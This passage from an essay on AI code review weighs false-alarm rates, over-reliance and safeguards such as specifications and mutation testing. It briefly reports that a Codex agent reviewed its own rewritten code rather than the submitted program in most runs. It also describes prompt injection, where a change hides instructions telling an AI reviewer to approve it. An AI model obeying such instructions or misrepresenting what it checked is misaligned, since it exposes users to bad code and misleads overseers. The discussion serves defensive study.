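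Asking for an explanation and a fix still produced more false alarms, but the increase was about two percentage points instead of 19. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. Farrag estimates that, for 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the longer prompt would produce two extra false alarms and about nine working repairs. The repairs probably justify the extra false alarms for a developer who reads the review, but not for an automated system that uses only the verdict.

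With either prompt, the models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. If one program in ten were defective, about one approval in 870 would be wrong. If checking an approved program cost $50 and had an even chance of finding a $2,000 defect when there was one, the check would save little more than a dollar on average. A developer who merged such code on the AI's approval would therefore not be over-relying on it. This supports Monperrus, but only for short, self-contained functions with written requirements. Gushchin notes that many kernel bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

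Individual models differed widely. After the stronger tests, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 2% of correct programs on a verdict-only prompt, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 25%. Farrag also tried OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6.2 Astra, which could run code. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran its own rewritten version instead of the program it was reviewing.

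An AI reviewer can give the same code different verdicts, although Monperrus describes agents' reviews as deterministic. When Farrag's models reviewed the same correct programs a second time, 28 of 167 rejections became approvals. A team that reruns a failed review until it passes will therefore get some approvals by luck.

### How false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of warnings false, because most code is correct. Suppose a reviewer flags 99% of buggy changes and 3.7% of correct ones. If ten in 100 changes are buggy, about a quarter of its warnings are false. That share rises to about two-thirds if only two are buggy. The same reviewer's warnings therefore become less useful as the code improves.

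A developer who keeps getting false warnings will reasonably start to skip them, and then miss the real ones. According to a case study by OpenAI, engineers at the software company Datadog often found the suggestions of earlier AI reviewers shallow or noisy and ignored them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the tool Datadog tried next, but kernel developers describe the same problem.

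In *Stop false review statements* (2026), kernel maintainer Kozlowski estimates that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings are false alarms and writes that he has stopped reading them. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct and that he trusted Sashiko significantly more than human reviewers. Neither gave a count. Their estimates may differ because Sashiko has better instructions for some parts of the kernel than for others, or because Kozlowski counts trivial remarks as false. The Linux Foundation puts the false-alarm rate below 20%, based on limited manual checks, and considers most of those cases debatable.

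People can disagree about how well AI reviews code partly because they count different things. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory for changes to the kernel's memory management. Andrew Morton, who was in favour, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug, the hit rate is 60% per review but 20% per comment.

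A reviewer that finds fewer bugs can help a team more if developers read more of its warnings. If a tool catches 80% of bugs but developers read only 40% of its warnings, they learn about 32% of the bugs. If another tool gives fewer warnings and catches only 50% of bugs, but developers read 90% of its warnings, they learn about 45%. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* reports that OpenAI accepted more missed bugs from its own reviewer in return for fewer false alarms.

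A developer who dismisses the AI's comments as noise is relying on it too little, but may still rely on it too much by treating a review with no comments as a sign that the code is safe.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer in the thread, pointed out a drawback that false-alarm rates don't measure. Inexperienced human reviewers also make poor comments, but they improve as others correct them, and the kernel needs more skilled reviewers. An AI reviewer does not learn from these corrections, so time spent answering it does not help train a reviewer.

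### What developers do with the comments

In practice, developers act on some AI review comments and reject many. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit reviews from 239 GitHub projects, including only reviews that had received feedback from developers. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest.

Companies report better results from their own tools. According to ZenML, authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from its reviewer, which runs on GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers who ignore a false alarm may never mark it, so the true share of incorrect findings may be higher. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the share of the company's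 pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Changes therefore get more feedback, but that doesn't necessarily mean fewer bugs reach users.

Merge rates are hard to interpret too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI were eventually merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the gap to noisy AI comments, but it could also arise if maintainers review the changes they already want and leave the others to the AI.

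The delays in Meta's 2024 trial and in the study by Cihan and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest, and current tools may cause less delay. Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average, far less than the day or more that an author may wait for a colleague. But if the author still has to wait for the colleague afterwards, the change does not reach users any sooner. Most of the time saving that Monperrus hopes for depends on removing the human reviewer.

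### When a person is still worth having

Whether to remove the human reviewer depends on how many defects she would catch that the AI missed, and whether those defects would cost more than her time. An ordinary catch rate doesn't measure this, because a reviewer who finds half of all bugs on her own adds nothing if the AI finds the same ones. The best way to find out would be to have people review changes that an AI had already approved and count the defects they found. None of the studies of AI reviewers described here did this.

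Whether a team should rely on an AI reviewer also depends on how much a missed defect would cost, which even a high average catch rate doesn't show because it counts all defects equally. Suppose two teams each have 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective, and an AI reviewer catches 95 of the defective ones without raising any false alarms. Suppose also that having people read the other 905 changes would cost $50 per change, or $45,250 in total, and uncover half of the five remaining defects on average. If each missed defect would cost the first team $200, the reading would save it an average of $500, so it should rely on the AI. If each would cost the second team $20,000, the reading would save it an average of $50,000, so it should pay for the reading.

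The defects that AI reviewers miss may well be expensive. Many may be errors like the free-delivery bug, which can't be found by reading the code alone. Adding more AI reviewers does little to catch these errors, because the reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

An ordinary human review might not catch such errors either. If the person reading the 905 changes knew no more about the requirements than the AI did, she might find one in 20 of the remaining defects instead of half. Her review would then save only $5,000, even if each defect cost $20,000. Monperrus is right that having a second reviewer read the same code can be a waste of time. A human reviewer is worth having if she knows something the AI doesn't, such as how the shop's vouchers are supposed to work, or is willing to ask.

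An average catch rate measured on accidental bugs is also a poor guide to how well an AI reviewer will stop an attacker who deliberately looks for what it misses. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a submitted change that tell the reviewer to approve it, a technique called prompt injection. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

Monperrus makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but those changes are hard to identify. Free delivery on orders over $50 looked like a routine feature, and the agent reported no doubt about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also expressed no doubt about the swapped fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment. People who looked only at the changes an agent was unsure about would have missed both bugs.

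## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Developers can't count on an agent to flag the changes that need a closer look, so teams need safeguards that work even when the agent is confidently wrong. Some safeguards change what the person does, and others make the check depend on something besides the model's interpretation of the task. Researchers have tested only a few of them with programmers, and much of the remaining evidence comes from studies of other tasks, such as flying aircraft, solving mazes and assessing photographs of meals.

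### Judging the change before seeing the AI's verdict

People who start from an AI review may look mainly at the code it flags, as Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggested. A team can try to prevent this by having the developer read the diff and write down her findings and a provisional verdict before she opens the AI's comments. She then revises her findings and verdict. This takes more of her time, and she will spend some of it finding faults that the AI had already listed.

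This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people commit to their own judgment before or while they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. For example, a hospital might require doctors to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

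| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. Accuracy on the meals the AI got right must therefore have fallen, from about 72% to 67% by these figures, presumably because forcing also led people to reject good advice. At those rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that forcing is best saved for work where the AI often fails or where accepting a mistake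 does much more harm than rejecting good code.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse, so a team that picks its review tool by popularity may pick the wrong one. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and those people liked them less than the ordinary designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short delay.

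Evidence from programming is more limited. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports that Meta removed a 5.5% delay by hiding its AI's draft fixes behind a click, so hiding AI output by default need not slow a team down. The reported results cover time, not defects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a company study of two tools, one in which the AI led the review and one that reviewers could consult. The study examined how developers perceived and used the tools, so it can't establish which approach finds more bugs.

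The kind of effort matters too. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared ways of making learners work before they could use an AI's solution. Making them trace the code and predict its values increased their mental load, but leading them through the problem before revealing the code did not. The paper advises against making people retype generated code, because it is repetitive, or sort through a mix of correct and incorrect code, because it confuses them.

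### Making the check cheaper

A developer who skips a check because it takes too long may do it if it becomes quicker. Under the stopping rule given earlier, developers should check more often if each check takes half as long.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

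1. In the first experiment, some people saw only the AI's answer and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which are slow to solve by hand, but not in small or medium ones.
2. The second compared the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". People relied on wrong answers more when they had the written directions. In a further analysis, the directions were no better than having no explanation.
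3. The third made the AI's mistakes more obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.
4. The fourth varied the reward for a correct answer. People over-relied less when it was 50 cents than when it was one cent.
5. The fifth measured how much money people would give up to have an explanation. They valued explanations more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

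An added explanation therefore helps if checking it takes less effort than checking the answer. Checking many explanations of code is like checking the written directions, because the reader has to match each sentence to a line. A model's explanation of the free-delivery code would have been accurate but would not have mentioned vouchers. In the maze experiments, every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible error, which made the task unusually favourable to explanations.

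For code, showing what the program does may be closer to the highlighted route. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that shows each variable's value beside the code and updates it after every edit. They gave 17 people, mostly students, two tasks with five AI suggestions each. Eight people had the live display, and nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

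All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly came from the group without the display. Three people accepted code that broke ties in the wrong order, and one of them had relied on a comment that wrongly said the code broke ties alphabetically. In the other task, three people ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked. The difference was not significant on either task alone (p = 0.206). Counted by person, five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it (p ≈ 0.03). This is stronger evidence, but weaker than if the researchers had planned the comparison.

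A live display takes reviewers little effort once a team has installed it, but it shows results only for the inputs that somebody tries. It would have shown sensible values for the free-delivery code with a $60 basket until someone added a voucher.

### Accountability, sign-offs and warnings

A team can also try to make people check more carefully by holding them accountable. In experiments, this usually means telling people that they will have to justify their performance. The evidence comes from outside programming and is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the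 time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

Unlike the students, professional pilots showed no significant effect when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made them accountable in simulated flights (*Automation Bias*). Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Professional developers may be more like the pilots than the students, in which case telling them they are responsible would add little.

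Accountability also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who had to justify their strategy took longer to make decisions and did worse at their own part of a task shared with an AI. They also gave the AI more resources, and it did better.

A required sign-off is a weak form of accountability because it records who approved a change but not how they checked it. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors. The developers who ticked every item on a guided checklist still missed most of the defects. A team could ask for something more specific, such as one input the reviewer tried and what happened. Reviewers may learn to fill a compulsory field with meaningless text. Asking for a result that a colleague can reproduce should make this harder, but both points are judgments, not experimental findings.

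Warnings have a poor record. In the same experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction that half of the crews received from the aid. It had no effect. She also varied the training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify them | 3.31 |
| Taught about omission and commission errors, and told to verify | 2.59 |

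Only the training about errors had a significant effect. With it, people followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than with ordinary training. It did not reduce the number of events people missed when the aid gave no alert, so training may not help developers catch bugs that an AI reviewer does not flag.

Two studies found no clear benefit from warnings that appear only when the AI is unsure. In the meal experiment, people who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only an explanation. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study in which highlighting the parts of generated code to which the model had assigned a lower probability did not change programmers' behaviour.

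A longer checklist is no safer a bet. In the security experiment described earlier, the 22-item list did no better than the seven-item one.

### Smaller changes and alternative designs

Reviewers are less likely to find a defect in a large change. Rahman and colleagues note that reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change, which raises the risk that they miss a defect there. Splitting the work into smaller pull requests puts each part nearer the start of a review.

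Suppose a change has four parts, each with a 14.3% chance of containing a $2,000 defect. A single $50 review of the whole change has a 15% chance of finding any given defect, so it prevents an average loss of $172. If the developer instead reviews each part separately, and each $50 review has a 50% chance of finding a defect in that part, the four reviews prevent an average loss of $572. After subtracting review costs, the benefit rises from $122 to $372, although reading takes four times as long.

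The two detection rates are invented, and experiments support them only indirectly. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test in which 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments when a tool changed the order of the files. That supports the idea that attention depends on position, but reviewers who comment more don't necessarily find more defects. Splitting a change can also hide problems in how its parts work together, so somebody still has to test the whole change.

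In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 82.8% of developers said they often broke complex tasks into smaller prompts. But an agent may combine the results of ten small prompts into one large pull request, which removes the benefit for the reviewer.

To address fixation, the developer can ask the model for two or three short design sketches that differ on a named decision, as suggested for the loyalty points, and choose one before the model writes any code.

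There seems to be no published trial of this practice with programmers, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Suppose comparing two sketches takes 20 minutes and replacing a bad design later takes three working days. The comparison then saves time on average if it prevents a replacement in more than 1.4% of cases. That is likely for decisions about what data to store, but unlikely for the wording of an error message.

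### Rules that a person writes or approves

None of these practices tells the developer what the managers meant by "orders over $50". For that, somebody has to state the rule independently of the code. An executable specification does this in a form that a computer can run:

```text
Given a basket with $60 of goods
And a $20 voucher
When the customer checks out
Then delivery is not free
```

Someone who knows the rule writes the scenario before the agent starts work. A programmer, or the agent, connects each line to commands that operate the shop's software, and the scenario runs after every change. The agent's free-delivery code would have failed the scenario before anyone reviewed it. Zietsman points out that an agent later asked to tidy the code may also remove a condition that looks unnecessary, which would make the scenario fail again.

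In Zietsman's experiments, scenarios caught all 15 planted bugs, including the medical-code bug that every AI reviewer missed. Because he wrote each scenario for a bug he already knew about, this shows that a computer can reliably enforce a stated rule, but not that people will think of the right rules in advance. A manager who forgets about vouchers, for example, will leave them out of the specification too. Writing scenarios also takes time from the people who know the business.

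A model can help by finding the questions that need answers. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that works as follows:

1. The developer describes a function in English.
2. A model privately writes several versions of the function and a set of possible tests.
3. The tool runs every test on every version and ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the versions.
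4. It shows the developer the top test and asks whether the expected result is right.
5. It discards the versions that conflict with her answer, then asks another question or shows her the remaining code.

To score a test, the tool counts the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the free-delivery function, of which six apply the $50 minimum before vouchers and four apply it after. All ten pass a test that expects free delivery on a $60 basket with no voucher, so that test scores 0/10, or zero. If the test adds a $20 voucher and still expects free delivery, six versions pass and four fail, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the developer sees the voucher question first. However, if all ten versions shared the same misreading, the voucher test would also score zero and would not be ranked higher, so correlated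 errors limit this safeguard as they limit a second reviewer.

Fifteen programmers who tried TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with it as without it, and reported a lower mental load, according to *Intent Formalization* (2026). In a separate simulation with four models, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct first-choice programs by about 46 percentage points. The simulated user's answers came from a correct program, so they were always right. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, real programmers missed about half of the wrong assertions. TiCoder's questions should be easier because each concerns one input and one result, but the gain in practice would probably still be smaller than in the simulation.

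A written rule can also guide an AI reviewer, which then compares the code with the rule instead of guessing what the code is for. Zietsman describes a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues gave an AI reviewer human-written specifications at a company. Developers adopted 90.9% more of its suggestions than they did with an ordinary AI reviewer. This figure measures adoption, not defects found. The suggestions may have been better, or developers may have found it harder to argue with a comment that cited a specification.

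### Testing many inputs, and testing the tests

A written example covers one case, while a property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For the shop, the rule might be that delivery is never free when the customer pays $50 or less. If the tool picks baskets worth up to $100 and vouchers worth up to $50 at random, each choice has a 25% chance of exposing the free-delivery bug, and ten choices have a 94% chance. The tool can generate cases like a $60 basket with a $20 voucher without anyone thinking of them, but someone still has to know that the rule concerns what the customer pays.

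Random inputs work less well for a bug that affects a single value. The discount bug appears only when an order has exactly ten items. With order sizes chosen uniformly at random from 1 to 100, 100 tries would find it only 63% of the time. A person who knows the rule can write a test for that boundary case in a few seconds, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would notice a fault. A tool makes one small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, they have missed it. The tool then restores the code and tries another change. Suppose the shop's discount function is now correct:

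```python
def discount(items):
    if items >= 10:
        return 0.05
    return 0
```

One set of tests checks that nine items get no discount and eleven get 5%. A second set also checks that ten items get 5%. Both sets run every line of the code.

| Mutant | Tests with 9 and 11 items | Tests with 9, 10 and 11 items |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Caught |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Caught | Caught |
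| `10` becomes `11` | Missed | Caught |
| `10` becomes `9` | Caught | Caught |
| `0.05` becomes `0.06` | Caught | Caught |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Caught | Caught |
| Mutation score | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

Line coverage is 100% for both sets, so only the mutation score reveals that the first set never checks the boundary.

Tests can get a perfect mutation score even when they check for the wrong results. The model's original function used `items > 10`, and its three tests wrongly required no discount for ten items. Those tests would also catch all six mutants of the faulty function, including the one that corrects it by changing `>` to `>=`.

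Mutation testing can still expose a misunderstanding if a person looks at the changes the tests missed. If the model had tested only nine and eleven items, its tests would have missed the change from `>` to `>=`. A tool could then have shown the developer the question she needed to take to the managers, which was whether an order of ten should get the discount.

Meta has used this method on seven software platforms. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool that planted 4,660 simulated privacy faults in the platforms' code and generated 571 additional tests. Keeping only the tests that increased line coverage would have discarded 277 of them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. These results concern planted faults and engineers' opinions, so they don't show how many real bugs the tests prevented.

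The main drawbacks are the computing time, because each mutant needs its own test run, and the effort of examining the mutants that the tests miss. Some of these are equivalent mutants, which don't change the program's behaviour. For whole numbers of items, `items > 9` means the same as `items >= 10`, so no test can distinguish them. Meta's automatic detector found 47% of equivalent mutants by itself and 96% after simple preprocessing of the code.

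### Measuring the catch rate with planted defects

Developers may stop checking too early because they overestimate how many defects the AI reviewer catches. A team can measure the catch rate by planting defects in realistic changes and putting those changes through its normal review. Someone who isn't reviewing keeps the list of defects and prevents the altered code from being merged. The team should also include some changes without planted defects, to measure false alarms.

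The same method can measure what human reviewers add, if the team shows them changes whose planted defects the AI reviewer has already missed.

Small samples produce imprecise estimates of the catch rate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted defects, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. In the earlier calculation, a look after AI approval was clearly worth $50 if the reviewer's catch rate was 40% and barely worth it at 80%, so a test with 20 defects would hardly help the team decide. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100 defects, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%.

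Repeated reviews of the same defect add less evidence than reviews of different defects. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared several AI review methods on eight cases, running each method three times per case. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. The p-value for this difference was 0.017 when the runs were treated as independent, but it rose to 0.0625 after Kwon accounted for the fact that runs on the same case tended to agree. A team with a limited budget should therefore plant more defects instead of repeating reviews of the same ones.

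The planted defects also need to resemble those in real work. A team that plants textbook errors will overestimate its reviewers if its real failures come from misunderstood requirements. Reusing defects that once reached customers should help, though published ones may be in a model's training data. People may also look harder than usual when they know they are being tested, so the team should spread the planted defects over several weeks.

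### A procedure for a high-risk change

Reviewers can't apply every safeguard to every change. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) recommends matching the effort spent on each part of a change to that part's risk. The researchers developed the proposal with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 software professionals. Like the related *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), the study covers what reviewers need and how they would like to work, but doesn't measure how many defects they find.

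Teams should judge risk by how much harm a mistake would do, because neither the AI's confidence nor the size of the change is a reliable guide. A change to how the shop charges customers is high-risk even if it is only a dozen lines long. The following procedure combines the safeguards for such a change, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Before any code exists, someone who knows the rule writes examples with expected results, including boundary cases and combinations such as vouchers. | Experiments in which models' tests caught more faults when the model had not seen the faulty code. That people will choose good examples is a judgment. |
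| 2. The model proposes further cases on which plausible versions of the code disagree, and the person answers them. | One small experiment with programmers |
| 3. The model sketches two designs that differ on a decision that would be expensive to reverse, and the person chooses. | Judgment |
| 4. The agent delivers the work in small pull requests and cannot edit the person's examples. | Judgment, with indirect evidence about attention |
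| 5. A tool runs mutation tests on the changed lines, and a person decides what each missed mutant means. | Use at Meta. That it will prevent real bugs is a judgment. |
| 6. The reviewer reads the change, tries a case of her own with the program's values on display, and writes down a verdict. | One small experiment with programmers on displaying values. The evidence for committing to a verdict first comes from outside programming. |
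| 7. Only then does she open an AI review, made in a new session with the written rule and preferably by a different model. | Experiments on code, with mixed results for both the new session and the different model |
| 8. She records which cases she tried and what happened, and answers for that record. | Mixed experiments outside programming |

If this procedure takes two extra hours at the earlier rate of $50 for 15 minutes, it costs $400. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of missing a $20,000 defect by more than two percentage points. Teams that can't do all eight steps should probably keep the first, because it is the only one that puts the managers' rule into the check before the model makes a guess.

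### A procedure for a trivial change

For a spelling correction on a help page, the same procedure would be a waste of money. By the earlier calculation, even one $50 look costs more than it saves when a mistake is this cheap, so a much shorter routine is enough:

1. An automatic rule confirms that the change affects only files the team has listed as low-risk. This is a judgment, but it guards against an agent that edits a price while correcting a spelling mistake.
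2. The existing tests run, and an AI reviewer checks the change in a new session. Experiments on short programs support relying on the verdict when the requirement is written down and a mistake is cheap.
3. The developer merges the change if both pass, without reading the code line by line. This follows from the cost calculation and not from a trial.
4. Someone reads a random sample, perhaps one change in 20, and records any defects. The sampling rate is a judgment. If a sampled change turns out to have altered what customers pay, the team removes that kind of file from the low-risk list.
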